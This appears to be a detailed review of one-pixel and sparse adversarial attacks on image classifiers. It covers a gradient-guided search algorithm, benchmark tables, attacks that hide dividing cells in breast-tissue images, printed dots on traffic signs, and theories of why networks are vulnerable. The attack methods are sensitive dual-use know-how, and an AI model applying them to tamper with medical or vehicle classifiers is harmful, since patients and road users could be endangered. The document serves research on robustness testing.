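A worked example shows how the prediction goes wrong. Take a pixel with a red value of 0.3, a green value of 0.6 and a blue value of 0.5, on the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the slopes of the margin are −0.2 for red, 0.1 for green and −0.05 for blue. To lower the margin, the attacker should raise red and blue to 1 and reduce green to 0, which turns the pixel magenta. The gradient predicts a fall of

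0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.225.

The prediction assumes that the slopes stay the same as the pixel changes to magenta. The squared length of the colour change is 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.5² = 1.1, so the error can reach 0.55λ, where λ is the upper limit on how fast the slopes vary. If λ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.055 and the margin is certain to fall. If λ is 0.5, the error can reach 0.275, and turning the pixel magenta might lower the margin by as much as 0.5 or raise it by as much as 0.05.

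A smaller step would be easier to predict but would waste the attacker's main advantage. Changing the pixel by a tenth as much would cut the largest possible error to a hundredth, but it would also cut the predicted gain to a tenth while still using up one of the k pixels.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how often this matters in practice by stopping a gradient-guided search just before step 1,000 and comparing the predicted effect of adding each pixel with its real effect. The correlation was −0.09 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and −0.21 on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. A perfect prediction would give 1 and chance would give 0, so at this stage the gradient was slightly worse than chance at estimating the gain from a new pixel.

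These measurements come from images that had already withstood almost 1,000 steps, so they reflect difficult cases. The gradient helped more earlier in the search. Before step 100 on the CIFAR-10 network, gradient-guided exchanges lowered the margin 1.8 times as often as the random exchanges of Sparse-RS, but this advantage had disappeared by step 1,000.

Some of the gradient's information remained useful for longer. Its signs show which of the eight extreme colours should work best for a given pixel. That colour was the best of the eight in 23% of cases on the CIFAR-10 network and 21% on the ResNet-50, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. Choosing a colour requires only three correct signs, while choosing a pixel requires comparing predictions for a thousand or more pixels, each with its own error.

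The gradient can also help identify which of the already changed pixels contributes least. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of these contributions was 0.43 on the ResNet-50, but only 0.14 on the CIFAR-10 network.

### Why accepting only improvements matters

An attack with a misleading gradient can still succeed if it checks each proposal before accepting it. The preprint illustrates this with a simple model of a CIFAR-10 image, in which 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful and each lowers the margin by the same amount. The attacker may change 20 pixels and succeeds once ten of them are helpful.

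First, suppose the attack accepts every proposal and the gradient contains no information about which pixels are helpful. Each new set of 20 pixels is then no better than a random draw. The chance that it contains at least ten helpful pixels is at most

C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 184,756 × 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten pixels out of 20. This is about one success in 70 million steps.

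Now suppose the attack makes equally blind proposals, exchanging one random pixel at a time, but keeps an exchange only if it lowers the margin. An exchange helps when it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. If the set already contains j helpful pixels, the chance of this is

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

The attack starts with no helpful pixels and finds the first after about 20 steps on average. Progress slows as the set improves, and the tenth helpful pixel takes about 45 more steps to find after the ninth. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps in total.

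The difference is so large because the second attack keeps each helpful pixel it finds, whereas the first has to find ten together by luck.

The model assumes that the effects of different pixels add up, which is only approximately true of real networks. In the preprint's measurements on real networks, the effect of an exchange correlated at 0.95 to 1.00 with the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing another. But an attack changes many pixels together, and testing single exchanges does not show that all their effects add up equally well. The figure of 70 million is also a worst case, because the gradients that sparse-PGD uses are rarely completely uninformative from the start.

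### Gradient-guided random search

The preprint's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to propose changes but accepts them only if the real loss improves. Like Sparse-RS, it starts by setting k random pixels to random colours. It computes the margin and the gradient for the altered image. Each step then has five parts.

1. **Score the pixels.** For every unchanged pixel, use the gradient to predict how much the loss would fall if the pixel took its best extreme colour. For every changed pixel, predict how much it currently contributes.
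2. **Choose what to exchange.** Draw some unchanged pixels to add, favouring those with high predicted gains, and the same number of changed pixels to remove, favouring those with low contributions.
3. **Choose the colours.** Give each new pixel the extreme colour indicated by the signs of the gradient, and restore the removed pixels to their original colours.
4. **Check the result.** Run the network on the new image. If the loss is lower, keep the exchange and use the new gradient. If not, undo it.
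5. **Avoid repeats.** After a failed exchange, do not propose any of the same pixels again until an exchange succeeds or too few other pixels are left to choose from.

The number of pixels exchanged at once starts at 80% of k and falls in stages to one. The search stops when the model misclassifies the image, or after 10,000 steps in the preprint's tests.

A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draws in part 2 favour the best scores. GRS first rescales the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. For pixels to add, T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is only about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For pixels to remove, T is 1, and the same difference makes a pixel about 7.4 times as likely to be drawn.

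GRS sets the two temperatures according to how reliable each ranking is. The predicted gains from new pixels are unreliable, so GRS follows them loosely and still tries many pixels with lower predicted gains. The ranking of pixels to remove is often more reliable, particularly on ImageNet, so GRS can follow it more closely.

Part 5 is necessary because the gradient stays the same until the search accepts an exchange. Without a list of recent failures, GRS would keep proposing the same few pixels with high predicted gains, even after tests on the network showed that they did not help.

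### Results on ordinary models

The preprint tested the attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network, using 2,000 test images, and on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, using 1,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Neither network has a defence against adversarial examples. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Access needed | CIFAR-10, k = 5 | CIFAR-10, k = 10 | ImageNet, k = 20 | ImageNet, k = 50 |
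|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | gradients of the target or a substitute | 61.1 | 36.8 | – | 42.2 |
| PGD₀ | gradients | 23.5 | 6.2 | – | 48.2 |
| σ-zero | gradients | 26.7 | 3.2 | – | 5.7 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | gradients | 18.6 | 4.0 | 42.7 | 21.9 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | gradients | 8.7 | 0.2 | 23.9 | 3.7 |
| Sparse-RS | queries only | 6.8 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | gradients | 5.7 | 0.1 | 17.6 | 2.6 |
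| GRS | gradients | 6.0 | 0.1 | 17.2 | 3.3 |

An ordinary network misclassifies almost every image when an attack changes a few well-chosen pixels. GRS changed ten pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and left only two of 2,000 images (0.1%) correctly classified. On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels, just 0.1% of the image, reduced the network's accuracy to 3.3%.

Accuracy falls steeply even between three and eight altered pixels. In a smaller test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, an earlier version of GRS left 21.8% correctly classified with three pixels and 0.7% with eight.

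All of these figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, because even the two strongest attacks miss some vulnerable images. With five pixels on CIFAR-10, GRS fooled the network on 14 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack fooled it on 20 that GRS missed. Counting an image as broken if either attack works reduces robust accuracy to 5.0%.

A model's apparent robustness can vary greatly with the attack used to test it. If GreedyPixel were the only attack used, the CIFAR-10 network would appear to withstand five-pixel changes on 61.1% of images, about ten times the GRS figure. In the preprint's test, GreedyPixel used the target network's own gradients, so a poor substitute model cannot explain the weak result.

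GRS's gains on these two networks are modest. It was about level with sparse-AutoAttack in all four tests in the table, and with 100 pixels on the ResNet-50 it was slightly but significantly weaker, at 0.9% against 0.3%. Its clear advantages over sparse-AutoAttack came on models trained to be robust. These comparisons come from the preprint that introduces GRS, although most of the rival attacks used their official code.

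On ordinary models, GRS mainly saves computation. The preprint counts a run of the network as one unit of work and a gradient computation as two more. By this count, GRS takes up to 30,000 units per image and sparse-AutoAttack takes up to 70,000. On one graphics processor, GRS took 138 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while the three parts of sparse-AutoAttack took 527 seconds in total when each ran on every image.

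### Which part of the search does the work

The preprint also tested GRS with parts switched off one at a time. When the attack accepted every proposal, robust accuracy rose from 6.0% to 17.5% with five pixels on CIFAR-10, and from 3.3% to 27.3% with 50 pixels on the ResNet-50. Without the check on proposals, the gradient-guided search was far weaker than Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients but checks every exchange.

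Removing the gradient had a much smaller effect. On the CIFAR-10 network, the earlier version of GRS left 5.8% of images correctly classified, and the same program with Sparse-RS's random proposals left 7.1%. The list of recent failures made practically no difference on either ordinary network.

This explains why an attacker who cannot compute gradients loses so little. GRS needs gradients, but Sparse-RS needs only the model's output and was less than one percentage point behind with five pixels on CIFAR-10. Sparse-RS also used only a third as much computation per step, so part of GRS's small lead may come from the extra computation rather than better choices. The preprint's comparison does not include BruSLeAttack or Williams's method. If their reported improvements over Sparse-RS hold for these networks, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks would be even smaller.

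The black-box attacks need the probabilities or scores, not just the label. This is presumably why *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, classes the original one-pixel attack as "semi-blackbox". Keeping an ordinary model's weights secret gives it little protection against few-pixel changes if users can see the probabilities and send 10,000 queries about the same picture.

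## One-pixel attacks on larger, medical and printed images

In benchmark tests, an attacker changes the exact pixel values the network receives. Outside a benchmark, other software usually shrinks, crops or compresses a picture first, so a change to one pixel may not survive. Larger pictures are also harder to attack even when the change survives. Results on medical images vary widely, from a 2–3% loss of accuracy to wrong answers on almost two-thirds of the images attacked.

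### What processing does to one pixel

A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has to shrink to fit a network that takes images of 224 by 224. If a program scales the shorter side to 224 by averaging, each new pixel combines about 179 old ones. Turning one black pixel white in the original then changes the new pixel by about 1.4 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. Other programs keep one pixel from each small area unchanged and discard the rest, so an attacker who knows the rule can alter a pixel that the program will keep.

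Cropping removes some changes altogether. A common procedure for ImageNet classifiers scales a picture to 256 pixels and keeps only the central 224 by 224. For a square picture, this discards 23% of the pixels, along with any change the attacker made to them.

JPEG compression spreads out a one-pixel change and weakens it. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Changing one pixel's brightness by 128 levels slightly changes the strength of most patterns, but none by more than about 31. At a medium quality setting, the finest patterns have rounding steps of about 100, so in a smooth area their share of the change usually rounds to zero. The broad patterns have steps of 10 to 20 and keep more of the change. The sharp dot becomes a faint smudge across the block.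 Colour changes usually suffer more, because most JPEG files store colour at a lower resolution than brightness.

An attacker can avoid all this by altering the picture after processing, as Su and colleagues did in their attack on AlexNet. Morshed and colleagues conclude that noise, compression and changes in lighting can easily disrupt a one-pixel attack outside controlled tests. They therefore recommend testing purely digital systems, such as online analysis of medical scans, against digital changes, and camera-based systems against both digital and physical changes.

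### Attacks on larger photographs

A larger picture gives the attacker more positions to search. The 400 starting candidates in the original attack cover up to 39% of the positions in a CIFAR-10 image, but less than 1% of those in a 227 by 227 photograph.

Each pixel also covers a smaller part of any object in a larger image. If a cat's ear takes up 4 by 4 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, it takes up 28 by 28 in the same picture at 224 by 224. One altered pixel then covers 1/784 of the ear instead of 1/16.

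Morshed and colleagues illustrate the effect of resolution by comparing a success rate of up to 68% on CIFAR-10 with about 16% on ImageNet. This exaggerates the difference, because the 68% comes from the Kaggle images, and the rate on the original CIFAR-10 test set was about 30%. The two experiments also used different networks and searches that differed in thoroughness, so they can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from resolution.

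In March 2026, Nam, Moon, Kim and Kil published an attack for larger images in *Scalable One-Pixel Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for High Resolution Images*. It uses the network's output scores but not its weights. According to Morshed and colleagues, it estimates slopes by finite differences, changing a value slightly and measuring how much the score changes. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step so that one misleading estimate has less influence. The attack targeted three convolutional networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. It needed about 50.3% fewer queries.

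Halving the number of queries makes an attack faster but does not increase the number of photographs with a vulnerable pixel. If the older method needed about as many queries as the AlexNet attack, the new one would still need more than 12,000 per successful attack. The "high-resolution" images in these studies are usually 224 by 224 pixels, and a 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 240 times as many pixels.

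### A breast-cancer classifier

The most detailed medical experiments come from a group at JAMK University of Applied Sciences in Finland. They attacked a classifier published by IBM that detects mitosis, or cell division, in images of breast tissue. Many dividing cells can indicate a fast-growing tumour. The classifier scores each image from 0 (normal tissue) to 1 (mitosis), and the researchers used 0.5 as the cutoff.

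The original microscope images are very large, but the classifier receives them in patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Each patch has 4,096 pixels, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 image but about a twelfth as many as a 224 by 224 photograph. The researchers altered the patches directly and saved them in PNG format, which loses no detail, so the altered pixel reached the network intact.

In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) let the attack use any colour. The attacker could submit images to the classifier through a web interface and saw only the score. The attack used differential evolution, with 200 candidates and up to 100 generations. The researchers used only clear cases, with an original score of at least 0.9 for mitosis images and at most 0.1 for normal ones.

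They report a 91% success rate for making mitosis images look normal (3,407 of 3,749). But this leaves out 1,594 of the 5,343 images they attacked, on which the search stopped after its first set of candidates. Across all the attacked images, the success rate was 64%, still about twice the rate on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

The opposite attack, making normal tissue look like mitosis, almost always failed. The paper gives a success rate of 84% (173 out of 205), but the researchers attacked 80,725 normal images, so 173 successes would be only 0.2%. Even this figure is doubtful, because the paper also gives a median score of 0.31 after the attack for the same 205 images, so at least half stayed below 0.5.

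The search was set to stop when all the candidates had nearly the same effect, which happened immediately on 99.7% of the normal images. Looser settings might have found more successful attacks, although the researchers report that changing the stopping rule's tolerance did not help.

### Hiding the pixel

The successful pixels were usually bright yellow and easy to spot on pink and purple tissue. Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen (2021), in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, therefore added a penalty for unusual colours. For mitosis images, the search minimised

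cost = 0.6 × mitosis score + 0.4 × colour difference,

where the colour difference compares the new pixel with the average of its eight neighbours.

The two aims can conflict. In an invented example, a yellow pixel lowers the score to 0.20 but has a colour difference of 0.60, so the weighted sum that the search minimises is 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36. A brown pixel lowers the score only to 0.55 but has a colour difference of 0.05, which gives 0.33 + 0.02 = 0.35. The search therefore selects the brown pixel, although only the yellow one changes the classifier's answer.

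The attacker again saw only the score. The search used 1,500 candidates for up to 20 generations, or about 31,500 queries per image. On 1,771 mitosis images, the attack reduced the average score from 0.97 to 0.78 but the median only from 0.98 to 0.94, because it greatly lowered the score on a minority of images and had little effect on the rest.

| | Any colour | Matched colour |
|---|---|---|
| Mitosis images attacked | 5,343 | 1,771 |
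| Score pushed below 0.5 | 64% | between 10% and 20% |
| Normal images attacked | 80,725 | 2,849 |
| Score pushed above 0.5 | at most 0.2% | none |

The highest score any normal image reached in the second study was 0.43. The researchers suggest that the classifier recognises mitosis by large dark shapes, which a single pixel cannot create. A bright pixel inside a dark shape may be enough to disrupt that shape.

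The starting scores may be another reason. A score s corresponds to a margin of ln(s/(1 − s)) between the two classes. The median mitosis image scored 0.98, a margin of about 3.9 in favour of mitosis. The median normal image scored 0.00001, a margin of about 11.5 in favour of normal tissue, so the attack had to shift its margin about three times as far. The 205 normal images in the first study's figures started at an average score of 0.048, so they were probably unusually easy targets.

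The attack works in the direction that is more worrying for patients, which is hiding dividing cells. This could make a tumour look less active, while a false alarm would probably lead a pathologist to take another look.

### Other medical images

Tests on other medical images give very different results. *Medical images under tampering* (Tsai and Lin, 2024) used differential evolution, a black-box search, to attack skin and tissue images from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical datasets. Morshed and colleagues give a figure of about 90% for this study, but describe it as both a success rate and an accuracy. They also report that greyscale images were more resistant than colour ones, and that images of plain background resisted attack. Greyscale images may be more resistant because the attacker can change only one value in a pixel instead of three.

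MedMNIST's standard images are 28 by 28 pixels, smaller than CIFAR-10's, so a high success rate on them would be weak evidence about full-sized scans. A test on 224 by 224 breast ultrasound images is more informative. According to the review, Huang, Sahel and others report in *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis* (2025) that one-pixel changes reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on these images from 88% to 69%. If both figures cover the same images, the changes made about 22% of the correct answers wrong. The review does not specify how much access the attacker had to the model.

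*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* reports that, in a test by Paul and others on images from the National Lung Screening Trial, a black-box one-pixel attack reduced accuracy by only 2–3%. The white-box fast gradient sign method, which can change every pixel, reduced it by 36%.

The lung result suggests that not all medical classifiers are easy to attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* describes experiments by Ma and others in which adversarial examples were easier to make for medical images than for ordinary ones. That may be true of attacks that can alter a whole scan, but the success of a one-pixel attack depends much more on the particular images and classifier.

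### A printed dot on a traffic sign

Huang, Jiang and Xia tried the attack on physical objects in *Deceiving Traffic Sign Recognition with Physical One-Pixel Attacks* (2023), also using differential evolution. Morshed and colleagues report a success rate of 25% at viewing angles from 0° to 45°. They do not give the number of signs or break the rate down by angle, so it is unclear whether the attack worked as well from the side as from the front. They also report that lighting and other conditions reduced the classifier's confidence by 9.2–10.9%.

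An attacker who alters one pixel's worth of a real sign is in effect putting a small sticker on it, which a camera close to the sign would record as many pixels. The study used a German traffic-sign dataset whose images researchers usually shrink to 32 by 32 pixels. If a sign 60 centimetres across fills such an image, one pixel corresponds to a square nearly 2 centimetres wide.

The sticker also has to line up with the pixel grid after the image is shrunk. If it is centred where four pixels meet, each pixel gets only about a quarter of the colour change. The alignment shifts as a car moves, so a sign that fools the classifier in one photograph may not fool it throughout the car's approach. A larger sticker would make alignment less important, but it would no longer be a one-pixel attack.

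### What people notice

Morshed and colleagues repeatedly call one-pixel changes imperceptible, but they also give a "human detection rate" of 81% for OPA2D, a 2021 system that combines a one-pixel attack with detection and defence. Elsewhere they describe the same 81% as "recognition". If it means that people spotted 81% of the altered images, most of the changes were perceptible, even though the review credits OPA2D with reducing the colour difference by 20%.

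The tissue studies did not test whether viewers noticed the altered pixels. Korpihalkola and colleagues called the yellow pixels "somewhat prominent" and judged the colour-matched pixels harder to see, though they noted that a black pixel in one colour-matched example was noticeable against its surroundings.

Visibility matters less if nobody looks at the altered image. The researchers point out that an attacker could insert the pixel just before the software analyses the image. A pathologist who opened the original slide would not see the added pixel, and might not open the slide at all if the software had already marked it as normal.

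### What the 32 studies cover

Morshed and colleagues provide the broadest overview of this research, but their figures need checking. In one comparison, they combine the 91% success rate from the first tissue study with the 4,620 images from the colour-matched study, in which the attack rarely worked. They also describe these images as greyscale, although that study was about colour. In the text, they credit the traffic-sign experiment to a different paper.

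Their account of how they selected the studies is also hard to follow. They found 3,929 records in three databases and removed 3,647 as duplicates, leaving 282. They probably removed many of those records for other reasons, because Google Scholar alone supplied 3,113 and would otherwise have had to list each remaining paper about 11 times. They also could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that looked relevant, so the final 32 may leave out useful work.

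The gaps they describe are more reliable than their success rates, because finding a gap depends on checking which experiments researchers ran, not on comparing unlike results. Most of the 32 studies used small or narrow datasets, and only four covered a wide range of images. The review rated 28 as reproducible but found complete code for only two.

The medical evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests, because four of the studies come from the Finnish group and use the same tissue dataset. The review's "high" vulnerability rating for medical imaging therefore depends heavily on one kind of image. One of the four, *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier* (Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues, 2021), examines the colours and positions of the altered pixels.

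Nearly all the networks in the review are convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, converts each patch into a list of numbers and combines information from all the patches through a mechanism called attention. One pixel is only 1/256 of a patch that size, which might dilute the effect of changing it, but attention can carry a change in one patch to every other patch in a single step.

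The review's summary of vulnerability by image type lists vision transformers among the reasons ordinary photographs are less at risk. The studies it covers do not support that claim, because none of the 32 measured whether dividing an image into patches, as these models do, protects against one-pixel attacks. The review also found almost no standardised tests on the image encoders of multimodal systems such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text.

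## Why changing one pixel can change the answer

The best-known explanations of adversarial examples deal with changes spread thinly over a whole image. A one-pixel attack concentrates the change in a single pixel, so they may not explain it. Few researchers have tested their explanations on one-pixel attacks, and much of what the explanations imply about these attacks is still calculation or conjecture.

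### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear classifier, in which the margin is a weighted sum of the colour values. The weights are the slopes of the margin, and they stay the same however far the values move. An attacker who may shift every value by a small amount ε can choose the direction of each shift to lower the margin. The margin then falls by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of values. Each shift may be too small to see, but an image has thousands of values, so the total fall can be large. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because about half of its shifts raise the margin and half lower it.

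They demonstrated this on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel value by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Neural networks are not linear overall, but they consist largely of linear parts. Even the most common non-linear part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), only replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Designers prefer parts that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argue that this behaviour also leaves networks open to attack.

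Su and colleagues argue that small changes adding up across many pixels may not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive, since their attack often succeeds by changing a single pixel.

### One pixel against 3,072 values

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images gives all 3,072 colour values weights of the same size, w, some positive and some negative.

| Change to the image | Effect on the margin |
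|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 in the worst direction | 3,072 × 8/255 × w ≈ 96w |
| Every value shifted by 8/255 in a random direction | typically about 1.7w |
| One pixel changed to any colour | at most 3w |

The worst-case shift of the whole image has about the same Euclidean length as turning a black pixel white, but it has 32 times the effect. On a 224 by 224 photograph, shifting every value by 4/255 would move the margin by about 2,360w, while one pixel could still move it by only 3w.

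In this classifier, a one-pixel attack can succeed only on an image whose margin is below 3w. Flipping an image with a margin of 30w would require a pixel whose three weights average at least 10w. A successful attack therefore needs an image close to the decision boundary, a pixel with unusually large weights, or some of both. In a real network, an attack may also succeed because a pixel's effect can depend on its new colour and on the rest of the image.

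The linear explanation correctly predicts that attacks on the whole image are much stronger than one-pixel attacks. Su and colleagues list success rates for the fast gradient sign method of 93.67% on NiN and 90.93% on VGG, against about a third for one pixel. The comparison is rough, since the higher figures come from earlier work. Goodfellow and colleagues set out to explain why changes too small to notice can fool a network. Turning a pixel from black to white is not a small change in that sense, so the reply from Su and colleagues does not refute their explanation.

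Several results fit the idea that vulnerable images lie near the boundary. Su and colleagues suggest it as a reason some networks and classes were easier to attack than others. The success rate was much higher on the degraded Kaggle images, and in the tissue study, the images whose classification a single pixel could change were those with the smaller margins. But none of these comparisons changed the margin alone, so other differences between the images may have contributed.

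Nearness to the decision boundary can't be the whole explanation. When AllConv assigned the dog picture to each of nine wrong classes, it was almost 100% confident every time. Even 99% confidence requires the wrong class's logit to exceed the true class's by at least 4.6, so the pixel must have moved the margin a long way.

### Counting the pixels that work

Researchers can check every pixel when the network is small. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) did this in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, using symbolic execution, a technique from software testing. The technique treats part of a program's input as unknown and works out which values would make the program follow a given path. In a ReLU network, the path is the pattern of which units are on (positive output) and which are off (zero output). As long as this pattern stays the same, each score is exactly a weighted sum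 of the pixel values.

Gopinath and colleagues took one training image of each digit from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale handwritten digits. For each of the 784 pixels, they used a constraint solver to look for a permitted value that would change the network's answer without switching any unit on or off. All ten images had at least one pixel with such a value.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
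|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that work | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 47 | 2 | 3 |
| New answer | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 or 8 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

The total is 126 of 7,840 pixels, or 1.6%, and 108 of them are in three digits. These counts are lower bounds because the solver excluded any change that switched a unit on or off.

The experiment shows that a one-pixel attack needs no non-linear behaviour. Within one linear piece, it is enough for some pixels to have a large effect compared with the margin. When the researchers ranked pixels by weight multiplied by current value, they never had to go through more than 21 to find one that worked, compared with as many as 169 when they ranked by weight alone. A likely reason is that a bright pixel in the pen stroke supports the correct answer, and its value drops a lot when the attacker turns it black. The pixels that worked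 lay on or near the strokes.

Small effects also added up. On the image of a 3, only one pixel could change the answer alone. The researchers then tested all 741 pairs of the 39 highest-ranked pixels and found 93 that changed it. The vulnerable pixel was in 38 of these, every pair it could belong to. The other 55 combined two pixels that could not change the answer separately, which is the accumulation Goodfellow and colleagues described, on a very small scale.

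The network was tiny, with ten units in each hidden layer, and only 92% accurate, which is poor for MNIST. Ten images are also too few to give a reliable success rate. Linear predictions are less dependable in larger networks, as the tests of gradient-guided search on difficult images showed.

### How a change spreads through the layers

Each layer of a convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Each filter produces a grid of outputs called a feature map. An output's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it.

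Changing a single pixel can affect many numbers within the first two layers of a network. The first layer of AllConv, one of the networks that Su and colleagues attacked, has 96 filters of 3 by 3. A pixel away from the edge of the image falls under each filter in nine positions, so changing it can alter 9 × 96 = 864 outputs. In the second layer, which also has 96 filters of this size, the change can reach 25 positions, or 2,400 outputs. The accumulation that Goodfellow and colleagues describe may therefore take place inside the network even when only one pixel of the image has changed.

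Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, followed this spread through a ResNet, a very deep convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the network on an image before and after changing one pixel and compared the feature maps in each layer. The resulting "propagation map" shows the largest difference at each position. In the corrected formula that Vargas and Su (2020) give in a later version of the paper, the map for layer i is

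PMᵢ = maxₖ |FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖᵃᵈᵛ|

where FMᵢ,ₖ is the output of filter k for the original image and FMᵢ,ₖᵃᵈᵛ its output for the altered one. A second version averages the differences over the filters instead of taking the largest.

In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and widened from layer to layer. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map and was close to the largest values the original image produced. This version of the map makes the spread look stronger than it is for most filters, because a position appears bright if even one filter responds strongly there. The averaged version showed that the difference was concentrated in some of the feature maps and stayed at about the same strength throughout the network.

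Failed attacks often looked much like successful ones. In one, the difference had almost disappeared by the last layer, but in two others it spread strongly. On a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and reduced the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, not quite enough to change the answer. On a picture of an aeroplane, confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

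Confidences that are all close to 100% can correspond to very different margins, which helps explain the aeroplane result. If the confidence was really 99.99% before the attack and the rest went to one other class, the fall to 99% would have cut the margin in half, from 9.2 to 4.6. A change of the same size could have flipped an image that started closer to the boundary.

Vargas and Su also averaged the maps over 1,000 attacks, of which 318 succeeded. The average strength of the difference in each layer did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The only visible distinction was that successful changes tended to lie nearer the centre of the image, while failed ones were more evenly spread. This may be because CIFAR-10 photographs usually show their subject in the middle.

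The maps show how one pixel can influence an entire deep network. They do not explain why that influence changes the answer for one image and not another, since it spreads strongly in both cases. Vargas and Su suggest that the altered pixel disturbs the network's saliency, meaning which parts of the image affect the answer most, so that the wrong part gains influence. They leave this hypothesis for others to test.

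### Moving the change to a neighbouring pixel

In their second experiment, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and succeeded on 1,638 with the ResNet and 2,934 with LeNet, a much older and simpler convolutional network. For each success, they restored the original image and made the same colour change somewhere else, once at one of the eight adjacent pixels and once at a random pixel.

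| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, share of all images | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a neighbouring pixel, share of successes | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change at a random pixel, share of successes | 4.9% | 3.1% |

On the ResNet, a successful change was about ten times as likely to work again at a neighbouring pixel as at a random one. By these figures, on an average vulnerable image, the same change would work at two or three of the eight neighbours and at about 32 of the 1,024 positions in the image. This is direct evidence that the network is more sensitive to some pixels than to others, as the linear example requires.

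Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than pixels or individual units, because neighbouring pixels feed into many of the same filter outputs. They cite as support the nearly identical results for neighbouring pixels on two very different networks.

The data do not fully support this conclusion. Moving the change by one pixel made the attack fail about two-thirds of the time, so the exact position still matters a great deal. A filter also applies a different weight to each pixel it covers, so two pixels in the same receptive field can have different effects. Gopinath and colleagues' network has no local receptive fields, because each unit in its first layer receives the entire image, yet every image they tested had a vulnerable pixel. Receptive fields may therefore explain why vulnerable pixels cluster in convolutional networks, but not why such pixels exist.

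### Patterns that people do not use

One-pixel attacks can exploit a network's unequal weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that training produces weights that leave a network exposed because those weights are useful. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it, and some of these patterns are easy to reverse.

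They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to indicate the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

Which features are robust depends on the threat model. Suppose cars had brighter highlights than frogs, so that the brightest value in a picture helped to tell them apart. Shifting every colour value by 8/255 would change this feature by at most 8/255, but one white pixel could raise it to the maximum. The picture's average brightness is more sensitive to the small shift, which can change it by 0.03. One pixel in a 32 by 32 image can change the average by at most 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A network may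 therefore rely on features that are robust to one kind of attack but not to the other.

The main evidence for the theory is an experiment in which nearly all the training labels look wrong.

1. Take an ordinary training image, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Make a small change to the image so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person, it still looks like a dog.
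3. Label the altered image "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a fresh network on the new set only, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The fresh network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. If the small changes were meaningless, the fresh network should have done little better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing among its ten classes.

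Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that slight traces of visible cat features in the altered "cats" could account for a small part of the accuracy. They also ran a stricter version of the experiment, in which the new label depended on the old one, so that every dog might become a cat. A network that learned only from visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats. The fresh network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it must have learned something useful from the small changes.

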